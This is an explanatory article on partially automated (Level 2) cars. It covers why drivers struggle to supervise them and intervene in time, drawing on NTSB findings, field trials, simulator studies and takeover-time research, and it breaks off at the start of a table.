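# Partially automated cars and drivers who cannot intervene in time

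## What the car does and what the driver must do

A partially automated car steers itself along its lane and controls its own speed, while the driver must watch the road and immediately correct the car's errors. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale of driving automation maintained by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), from the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute, dates the arrival of such systems in the United States to the 2014 model year. The first fatal crash involving such a system that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated happened in 2016 at Williston, Florida. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have since argued over whether people can monitor the car well, who should be held responsible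 for a crash when they do not, and whether the car is under meaningful human control.

### A motorway journey

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how BlueCruise, a hands-free system, works in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, an electric car. On an ordinary trip, the driver steers onto the motorway by hand, sets a cruising speed of 70 mph (113 km/h) and switches BlueCruise on. The system starts only if the lane has visible markings on both sides, the car is in the middle of the lane, and the driver is looking at the road ahead with her hands on the wheel.

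From then on, adaptive cruise control holds the chosen speed and slows the car to keep a gap behind any slower vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In Blue Zones, Ford's name for stretches of motorway that meet its mapping and road-geometry criteria, a different symbol appears on the instrument panel and she may take her hands off the wheel.

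For twenty minutes the car does nearly everything a passenger would recognise as driving. When a lorry pulls in ahead, the car drops back, then returns to 70 once the lorry leaves. The driver does little that a passenger would notice, but she has to keep watching the road, judge whether the car is doing the right thing, and stay ready to steer or brake. A camera on the steering column tracks her gaze and alerts her if she looks away from the road for more than five continuous seconds.

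When the Blue Zone ends, BlueCruise switches from hands-free mode to a mode that requires hands on the wheel. A message about the change lights up in front of her, and she puts her hands on the wheel.

Some miles later, she is driving hands-free again in another Blue Zone when the van ahead changes lane and reveals a broken-down car stopped in her path. Her adaptive cruise control will not slow for it, because Ford designed the function to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The instrument panel shows no warning, and her car continues down the centre of its lane at about 31 metres per second. Unless a separate emergency braking system acts, avoiding a crash depends on her noticing the obstacle and braking or steering in time.

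### The SAE levels

SAE International's standard classifies driving automation systems by which parts of the driving are done by the car and which by the driver. One part is steering and controlling speed. Another is noticing and responding to things such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a lane closure, which the standard calls object and event detection and response. The classification also depends on who performs the fallback, which means taking over when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

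| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to hazards | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, when the car signals |
| 4: high automation | Car | Car | Car, within set conditions |
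| 5: full automation | Car | Car | Car, everywhere |

For a driver, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. Up to Level 2 she is still driving, even with her hands off the wheel and her feet off the pedals. The chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". From Level 3 up, the car does all the driving while certain conditions hold, and the driver may look away. *Levels of automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, describes a Level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the feature alerts the driver early enough for her to resume driving. Mercedes-Benz has sold a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the United States.

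The levels describe how the work of driving is divided between the car and the driver, not how well the car drives. A car that handled all but one in ten thousand hazards would still be at Level 2 if its maker relied on the driver to watch for the remaining one. A hands-free system is also Level 2 so long as the driver must supervise it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) notes that a driver using assistance features generally has responsibilities similar to those of a driver in a car without them. The NTSB, by contrast, describes the Level 2 driver's primary role as having shifted to that of an automation monitor. The first description seems right about responsibility but would mislead as a description of the work, because steering and braking by hand force a driver to attend to the road and supervising does not.

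### The systems on sale and how common they are

Carmakers sell Level 2 systems under a confusing range of names. *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a June 2025 presentation by Matt Moore of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute, lists systems that the Insurance Institute had rated, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, BMW's Active Driving Assistant Pro and Volvo's Pilot Assist. Since 2024 Tesla has called its more capable product Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Only "Supervised" is accurate, because the driver has the same duty to watch as a driver using BlueCruise, even though the system steers on city streets as well as motorways. In China, BYD sells God's Eye, XPeng sells XNGP, and Huawei supplies its Qiankun system to several other brands.

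The commonly quoted figure that 54% of new American cars have lane centring comes from *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), by PARTS. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle standards and can seek recalls. Nine carmakers, with about 80% of the US market, reported the equipment each vehicle had when it left the factory. Lane centring rose from 0.8% of their 2015 models to 53.9% of their 2023 models, counting vehicles built up to the end of July 2023.

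But that figure is too high as a measure of partial automation, because Level 2 requires lane centring and adaptive cruise control to work at the same time, and only 33.8% of the 2023 vehicles had the combination. Tesla is not among the nine makers, so neither percentage describes the whole market.

The share among cars on the road is much smaller, because cars last a long time. The Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that about 5% of registered vehicles in 2023 had adaptive cruise control with lane centring. It was available on 12%, as standard or as an option, but many buyers of those models had not paid for it. In May 2025 the institute forecast that the share would reach 24% by 2029, according to the National Safety Council, an American safety charity. If that is about right, the number of drivers with access to one of these systems will have grown nearly fivefold in six years. Equipment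 counts don't measure how many drivers switch the systems on, or how often.

### Why a Level 2 system misses hazards

The table above assigns hazard detection at Level 2 to the driver, but the car does some of it. The Ford, for example, slows for a lorry on its own. SAE International's standard describes Level 2 as capable of only limited object and event detection and response. As the NTSB quotes it, there are "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to". The definition therefore allows for misses, so a car that fails to react to an obstacle may have a defect or may be working as its maker intended. The driver must be ready to respond in either case.

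Some of the gaps are easy to list, and a driver could learn most of them in a week. Moore notes that adaptive cruise control typically does not stop for traffic lights or signs, may respond slowly when another car cuts in, and may have trouble sensing certain types of vehicle. Lane following stops working where there are no lane markings, for instance across a junction, and some systems cannot steer through a sharp bend.

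A stationary car on the motorway is harder to detect. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but overpasses, signs and bridge supports also return an echo, and from a distance the car's software may confuse them with a stopped vehicle. At 70 mph, a false detection can make the car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind. If the software responds to weaker evidence, it misses fewer stopped cars but brakes more often without cause. No setting eliminates both errors with the same sensors, so Ford's engineers had to choose between them. For adaptive cruise control above 65 mph, Ford chose to accept missed detections, and told the NTSB that it believed the weight it gave to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

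There may be a good engineering reason for that choice, but it leaves the driver to deal with a hazard at the speeds where she has the least time to react, and she has little way of knowing this. The owner's manual warns that adaptive cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but the NTSB found that the manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off. A driver who has watched the car stop behind queues at 40 mph has good reason to expect the same at 70.

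The car can also miss events that don't involve an object, such as a change in the speed limit. If roadworks lower the limit but leave the lanes as they were, BlueCruise keeps driving smoothly at the speed the driver set, which is now too fast, unless she has also turned on an optional function that reads speed limits.

### Takeover requests and silent failures

The driver needed to respond to both the end of the Blue Zone and the broken-down car. She received a message about the end of the Blue Zone, but would have to notice the broken-down car herself.

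A takeover request is a signal from the car telling the driver to resume driving. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, called this a "request to intervene" and defined it as a notification that the human should "promptly begin or resume" the driving task. Level 3 cars depend on these signals because the driver may be looking at something else. Level 2 cars give some similar warnings, such as when BlueCruise requires the driver's hands back on the wheel.

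A silent failure is an error by the automation that comes with no warning. The software can warn the driver of a limit only if it detects that limit, such as missing lane markings, the end of the map, or a sensor that has stopped sending data. If it has not classed the shape ahead as a hazard, it neither brakes nor sounds an alarm. This is why Moore tells users of lane following to be ready to take control "without warning", and why more or louder takeover requests would not by themselves solve the problem.

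Drivers can easily confuse alerts about their attention with takeover requests. The chime that sounds after five seconds of looking away depends only on the driver's gaze. A driver who hears no chime may wrongly conclude that the road ahead is safe.

### Emergency braking is a separate system

Most of these cars also have automatic emergency braking, which might help when the driver cannot intervene. It applies the brakes when it predicts a collision, whether the driver or the car is steering, and it works in cars with no driving automation. It is also far more common than partial automation, and PARTS found it on 94% of the 2023 vehicles in its data.

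Engineers distinguish adaptive cruise control from emergency braking by how long each acts. People often confuse the two because both can slow a car behind another. *Safety Impacts of Active Safety and Driving Automation Features* (2025), an SAE research report, separates features that act intermittently to avoid or soften a crash from features that take over some or all of the driving. Lane centring and adaptive cruise control belong to the second group because they run for minutes or hours. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard, bases this distinction on the fact that a momentary intervention does not change the role of the driver, who is driving both before and after it.

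Emergency braking in the 2022 Ford may not catch what partial automation misses. The driver can turn it off for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise, although it comes back on the next time she starts the car. More seriously, it relies on the same forward-facing radar and camera as the partial automation, and it must detect a hazard with a high degree of certainty before it brakes, since a false emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that certainty for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night. Emergency braking is therefore weakest against much the same hazard that the cruise control does not respond to.

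Drivers need time to begin responding after a danger becomes visible, and *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a safe Level 2 feature must allow for that time. If the feature fails without warning at motorway speed, the driver may have very little of it. She must intervene whenever the car errs, whether or not it warns her, but she may be unable to do so in time.

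## Why drivers stop watching and trust the car too much

Supervising a partially automated car means watching for an event that may not come for months. Psychologists studied this kind of work in radar operators, pilots and control-room staff long before carmakers gave it to the public, and they concluded that people do it badly. They disagree somewhat about why, which matters in practice because a driver whose attention has faded needs different help from one who is looking straight at a stopped car and believes her car will brake for it.

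### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed echoes late in a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his test, a simplified version of the job. Volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were easy to see, but the volunteers missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

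The result applies only roughly to driving. A road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, which should help drivers pay attention. But Mackworth's volunteers saw a double jump every few minutes, while a driver may go months without having to correct her car. She can also be distracted by her phone, whereas the volunteers had nothing else to do.

Researchers who study drivers mostly agree that people are bad at monitoring a car that drives itself. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review of the ethics of partial automation, call people notoriously inefficient at sustained watching. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, argue that a driver who only monitors has too little to do, so she becomes less aware of the traffic around her and reacts late or incoherently when something happens. They add that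 this is not purely her choice, because human attention works that way.

Eye-tracking studies support the claim that drivers watch less well. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises earlier work on hands-free Level 2 driving, in which drivers' gaze wandered more widely and they looked less at the centre of the road and at places where danger might appear. In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021), Alberto Morando and colleagues compared where drivers looked just before and just after they switched Autopilot off. The drivers looked at the road less beforehand, while the car was still steering. A driver who is about to take over is likely to watch more closely than usual, so the comparison may understate the difference.

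In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers using hands-free automation also began steering or braking in response to a developing hazard significantly later than when they drove by hand, and had less time left before a collision. Most of them had responded proactively when driving by hand.

Fading attention explains why a driver stares at the road and takes in little. But drivers also quite often decide, in some sense, to pick up a phone or unwrap a sandwich, and that decision needs a different explanation.

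### Losing awareness and practice

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave her the tasks they could not automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. To take over well, she needs practised skill and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. She used to get both from running the plant by hand, but the machine now runs it. Worse, the machine will probably hand over when something unusual is happening and the task calls for more skill than normal.

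In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) describe the irony that the better a car's automation is, the less attention drivers pay to the traffic and the less able they are to resume control.

Researchers often describe a driver who has lost awareness as "out of the loop". *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses definitions from earlier work that separate physical control of the car from monitoring of the road. A driver doing both is in the loop. A driver who monitors without steering or braking is on the loop, which is where a driver using Level 2 is supposed to be. A driver who stops monitoring is out of the loop, even if her hands are on the wheel, though there are no sharp boundaries between the three states.

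The evidence for lost awareness is much better than the evidence for lost skill. Drivers who rarely handle a car may well forget how, but the field trials described below lasted four weeks, too short a time to show it. In the largest of the Volvo trials, the volunteers also drove by hand for more than three-fifths of their time on main roads, so they had plenty of practice at ordinary steering and braking. They seldom practised noticing without help that the car had missed something, deciding that it would not respond, and acting. Ordinary driving does not teach this, because drivers who steer for themselves never have to judge whether the car has detected an obstacle.

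### How trust grows

*Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, gave the field its terms for trust. It calls relying too much on a machine "misuse" and neglecting a useful one "disuse". Misuse is close to what investigators now call over-reliance. The NTSB, for example, found that the driver of a Ford that hit a stopped car in San Antonio in 2024 had depended too much on the automation and failed to monitor it properly.

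This trust has a reasonable basis. A driver who has covered 5,000 uneventful miles has real evidence that her car is reliable, but only in the situations she has met. Even if the car seldom errs, it does not follow that she can stop watching, because a single error at motorway speed may kill someone.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the experiments. They concluded that people neglect an automated task mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that experts do it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not fix it. On this account, drivers have limited attention and shift it away from whatever seems to work without them. This explains phone use and eating behind the wheel better than Mackworth's result does.

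If trust grows with use, drivers should be more distracted after some weeks with a system than at the start. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab tested this by lending people cars fitted with cameras. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, its Level 2 system. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, there was little or no difference in disengagement between automated and manual driving when the volunteers first received the cars. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start.

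Ian Reagan, who led the trial, also said that drivers accustomed to the lane centring were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually (quoted in The Truth About Cars, *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement*, 2020). The ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is, because people driving manually almost never do this.

In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues repeated the exercise with 29 more drivers around Boston. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. They coded video for activities that occupied the driver's eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The table gives the share of driving time spent on these activities on limited-access roads at speeds above 25 mph.

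| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved as the trust account predicts. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because the system was new and a little alarming. Later they were more distracted with it. But the last column shows that these figures come from very little driving. Group B's 24.7% represents about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities in total across ten people, so one person's long meal could have changed it.

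Group C accounts for most of the hours, and its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Perhaps they learned to trust the car within days because they used the system far more. Another possible explanation is that the researchers stressed the system's benefits when introducing it to Group C, whereas they had told the earlier groups more about its limits. Group C's drivers may also have been people who did other things while driving more often, as their figures for driving by hand suggest. Reagan and colleagues cannot separate these explanations and do not claim to.

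A further problem with all of these comparisons is that the volunteers decided when to switch the system on. If they chose straight roads with light traffic, they might have been more willing to eat or use a phone there anyway. A driver might even switch Pilot Assist on because she wanted to eat. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that distraction and partial automation occur together than of how much of the distraction the automation caused.

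Drivers can also learn to satisfy the car's attention checks without paying more attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, and the car reminded them 3,858 times to show that they were paying attention, usually by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which reminders escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned how long they could wait before responding.

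About half of the reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so their number is a poor measure of inattention. The video, which is better evidence, shows that as the weeks passed, drivers more often looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did things other than driving in the seconds around each reminder. One person interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of people who use Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, similarly recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone.

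#### What happens when the car shows its limits

If uneventful miles build trust, drivers might stay more alert in a car that sometimes needs them to take over. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Munich simulator in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute city drives over about ten days, using a hands-free system that alerted them when they looked away too long. For 22 of them, the system handled everything. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times in each drive, such as at a difficult left turn, and issued a takeover request four seconds before switching itself off. Before every drive, the researchers reminded everyone to monitor the system, but they left a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach.

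Nineteen minutes into the last drive, the car failed while its display showed no fault. It was approaching a construction barrier in its lane and did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barrier. At 30 km/h, a driver had nearly six seconds after passing the sign before reaching the barrier.

Among drivers whose car had always coped, 19 of 22 intervened only after passing the sign or not at all, eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of those eight hit the barrier. Among drivers who had experienced the system's limits, 15 of 23 intervened that late or not at all, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one of those four hit the barrier. The second group also reacted significantly faster overall. The collisions are too few to compare the groups, but three people hit a barrier that attentive drivers should have avoided easily, after only about two hours'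 experience with the system.

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering the car's limits calibrates drivers' trust. Without the reaction times, I would give that conclusion less weight than they do, because the group that encountered limits already reported lower trust before its first drive. The researchers ran the two groups several months apart and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the outset. Still, the result fits older laboratory work. In 1993 Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people supervising a machine of constant reliability caught fewer of its failures than people supervising one whose reliability varied.

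Drivers' trust, measured by questionnaire before each drive, rose over the five sessions in both groups. The share of time they spent looking away from the road stayed at around 20%, possibly because of the alerts. Individual glances away seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test this change statistically.

Experiencing a failure may make drivers more watchful only briefly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people drive a simulated car that failed during the drive. Drivers' trust dropped at once but then recovered fully, and their monitoring rose when the failure began and fell again when it ended. However, the simulated car was Level 3, and drivers of Level 2 cars might stay wary for longer.

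### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Making drivers look at the road may not be enough, although all of the accounts so far suggest it as the remedy. Victor and colleagues, most of them employees of Volvo Cars, showed why in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The most discussed result concerns 76 of those drivers, whose responses Pipkorn and colleagues later examined frame by frame.

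Each of the 76 participants spent half an hour supervising a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a track near Gothenburg. The automation seemed excellent because a safety driver in the back seat was secretly driving the car. Beforehand, the researchers told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and gave objects in the lane as an example of something the car could not handle. During the drive, they sent a reminder to anyone who looked away too long or too often.

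Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either an inflatable replica of a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The XC90 did not brake or warn the driver. The object had been visible for a few seconds from the top of a rise, eleven seconds before the car would reach it, so it was not a complete surprise.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, and none of them braked. Of those 21, about half never started to steer, and a third never touched the wheel. Yet nearly everyone in the experiment was watching the road throughout the last two seconds. Most had looked surprised typically about seven seconds before reaching the object, when they had seen only the view from the rise.

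In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how this expectation delays a driver's response. As a car nears an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows on the driver's retina. A person driving by hand brakes once the image grows faster than she expects. If she expects the car to brake, she tolerates more growth, because for a while the scene looks the same as it would if the car were about to brake. By the time it looks wrong, she has too little distance left to stop. They cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control silently failed, and its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake.

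Having to hold the wheel made no evident difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not. Drivers hit the replica car at almost the same rate as the bag of rubbish, eight times out of 30 against 13 out of 46, which suggests that they were not simply content to run over rubbish.

All 21 crashes involved drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. The 26 drivers who reported low trust all avoided it, but so did more than half of the 46 who reported high trust, so trust alone did not produce a crash. The researchers also asked about trust only after the event, and drivers who had just sat still while the car hit something may well have said they trusted it, whatever they felt at the time. Participants might also have been trusting the experimenters, one of whom sat behind them on a closed track. People are probably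 less passive on a public road, so the 28% should not be read as a crash rate for ordinary driving.

The 21 drivers were looking at the obstacle at the end, but about 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour, according to an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. Trust and inattention seem to have gone together. Trust may have led drivers to stop watching the road, which may have left them poorly prepared to revise what they expected. The experiment shows that a driver can have her eyes on the danger, and in some cases her hands on the wheel, and still fail to understand that she has to act.

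One can also make the opposite mistake when interpreting such studies. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), most participants did not intervene when a hazard suddenly appeared after a couple of hours on public roads, and the researchers inferred that they trusted the system. But the car swerved by itself to avoid the hazard, so not intervening was the right response. Drivers cannot know in advance whether the car will avoid a hazard.

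### Names, advertisements and manuals

Drivers also form beliefs about the car before they drive it. Banks and colleagues argue that a name such as Autopilot suggests the car can fully drive itself, and that marketing shapes the idea of the system that drivers use to predict what it will do. Driving without problems then reinforces that idea. They mention Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, who recalled a Tesla service representative telling her that the automated systems were 100% reliable.

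Eric Teoh of IIHS isolated the effect of names in *What's in a Name?* (2020). He gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems, without saying which company made them, and asked what would be safe to do while using each. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, which included Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist. Most respondents had no experience with the systems, so the survey measures first impressions, which an owner has many chances to correct.

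*Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2022), by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at IIHS, surveyed about 600 regular users. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The systems' names cannot be the main reason for that order, because people who knew only the names thought Super Cruise was less capable than Autopilot. Super Cruise lets its users drive hands-free, which may affect their view of the system more than its name does. Buyers who like delegating may also choose it for that reason. Drivers who feel this comfortable may still stay awake and watch the road, but the feeling seems a bad sign in someone whose job is to be suspicious of the system.

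At a 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, accused carmakers of marketing partial automation as a safety improvement that lets drivers turn their attention elsewhere. She showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretended to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station.

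The makers reply that they tell drivers the truth. Ford and others stress that their systems do not replace the driver, who must be ready to take control at any time. Tesla's instructions, quoted by Calvert and colleagues, require "the continual and full attention of the driver" and warn that many unforeseen circumstances can impair the system. Some drivers certainly ignore clear instructions, and the manual is not at fault when they do. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021) lists misuse reported in earlier studies, including drivers ignoring warnings to hold the wheel and deliberately testing where a system stops working.

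The reply has weaknesses as a general defence, though. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, pointed out at the same hearing that makers disclose the difficulty with stationary vehicles only in owner's manuals, which many people never read in full. Even a driver who read the Mach-E's manual would not have found the 65 mph cut-off in it. An instruction to be ready for anything is accurate, but it doesn't help drivers know which hazards to expect.

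Better instruction might not help enough. The Volvo track experiments come close to a test of this, because 60 of the 76 drivers had classroom training on the system's limits shortly before they drove, far more instruction than a buyer gets from a manual. Pipkorn and colleagues' breakdown by group shows that 12 of the 45 drivers in the three groups where everyone was trained crashed. They had heard that the car might not respond to an object in its lane, and they met one half an hour later. There was no untrained group for comparison, so training may have prevented some crashes, but it did not prevent all of them. Drivers who learned about a limit in the classroom may still fail to recognise it within three seconds when the car has made no mistakes for thirty minutes.

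Nkusi and colleagues recommend that cars warn drivers of their limits readily, even if some warnings are unnecessary. In their simulator, drivers who had received many takeover requests coped better with the one failure that came without any. The researchers had considered that frequent requests might instead lead drivers to expect a warning before every failure.

### When a more reliable car crashes more

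Improving the automation reduces how often a driver has to step in. But if, as the trust account suggests, it also makes her less likely to step in when she must, part of the improvement is lost, and in the worst case all of it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose that car A needs its driver to rescue it once in every 10,000 miles, and that drivers miss 1% of those rescues. The crash rate is the rate of rescues multiplied by the share missed:

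1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000, or one crash per million miles.

Car B is ten times better and needs a rescue only once in 100,000 miles. Its drivers have come to trust it, and they miss 20%:

1/100,000 × 20/100 = 1/500,000, or one crash per 500,000 miles.

Car B needs rescuing one-tenth as often as car A but crashes twice as often, because its drivers miss 20% of the necessary rescues, compared with 1% for car A. Making rescues ten times rarer reduces crashes only if the share that drivers miss rises less than tenfold, which here means it stays below 10%. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver of car A would carry out a rescue about every ten months. A driver of car B would wait more than eight years for her first, and might sell the car before then. The difference between these intervals illustrates Bainbridge's point about practice.

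The calculation assumes that a crash follows every time a driver fails to take over when needed, that these crashes are all equally severe, and that nothing else causes a crash. In practice, some of these failures don't lead to a crash, and automatic emergency braking would prevent some of the crashes that the driver doesn't. Drivers also sometimes cause a crash by intervening when the car was driving safely.

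The example depends most on the assumption that the share of failures drivers miss rises from 1% to 20%. Research gives good reason to expect this share to rise as the car improves, but nobody has measured how steeply it rises on real roads. If it rose only to 5%, car B would crash half as often as car A. The example therefore shows that better automation can make a supervised car more dangerous, but not whether it has done so for any car on sale.

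It also treats all rescues as equally difficult. In practice a better system handles the easy cases, so those left to the driver of car B may be stranger and give her less time. An attentive driver may have several seconds to respond when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, but only two or three when a stopped car is hidden behind a lorry.

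## How long a driver needs to take back control

An average driver takes about two or three seconds to begin braking or steering after a warning, not counting the time the car then needs to slow down or change course. That figure comes from many experiments, but most of them gave takeover requests to people in simulated Level 3 cars. A driver whose Level 2 car fails silently should already be watching the road, which saves her time, but the lack of a warning delays her response.

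### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading in a Level 3 car when a takeover request sounds. She has to notice it, look up, and work out what is ahead and in the lanes beside her. She must then decide whether to brake, steer or both. She may have to put something down before she can get her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedal. Then she has to carry out the manoeuvre without skidding or hitting a car alongside. These steps overlap, because her hands can move while she is still making sense of the scene.

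Touching the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is in control. Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers with five seconds' warning looked at the road after 0.7 seconds on average and touched the wheel after 1.5. Reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on Level 3 takeovers, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly varied with the traffic situation. Understanding the situation and choosing a response take longer when the situation is complicated.

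Many researchers stop timing at the driver's first deliberate input. They commonly define this as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel, because smaller movements may only steady the car. This input is just the start of the driver's response, and it may be the wrong one.

### Five or seven seconds of warning

Much of the later research copied the design of an experiment reported in *“Take over!”* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h (75 mph), with automation of the kind now called Level 3. They told the participants that the automation was flawless and gave them a visual search task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed a crash in their lane, just as a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half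 of the participants were then five seconds from the crash, and half were seven. The middle lane was empty, so they could either stop or steer round the crash.

With five seconds' warning, drivers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.27. With seven seconds' warning, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65. Drivers given the longer warning first braked or steered about 0.8 seconds later, which left them about 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

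Drivers taking back control manoeuvred more sharply than those already driving by hand. Their highest acceleration, combining braking and cornering, averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds' warning, compared with 2.89 m/s² in a separate group who came upon the same crash while driving by hand, without any warning. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.67 and 1.78 m/s². Only a minority of the drivers who changed lane looked over their shoulder first, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot. Three drivers in the five-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

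After exclusions, Gold and colleagues analysed just 28 people in the automated car and 13 driving by hand, and only five of those 13 had the five-second version. The results are good evidence that distracted drivers coming back from automation respond later and more harshly than people already driving. They are weaker evidence that seven seconds of warning produces smoother driving than five, because the difference in acceleration between those two groups could easily be chance.

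Later researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Some use the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre and count a longer time as better. But a driver can keep that time long by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the car behind. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in use and warn that studies using different ones can reach opposite conclusions.

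### The average across 129 experiments

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. The lowest was 0.69 seconds, and the highest was 19.79 seconds, in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

As that last figure suggests, drivers take longer to take back control when they have more warning, which is the most consistent result in this research. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), an earlier review of 25 experiments, found the same pattern for the four most common warning times. In the table, the last column is the first minus the second.

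| Warning given | Average takeover time | Time left for the manoeuvre |
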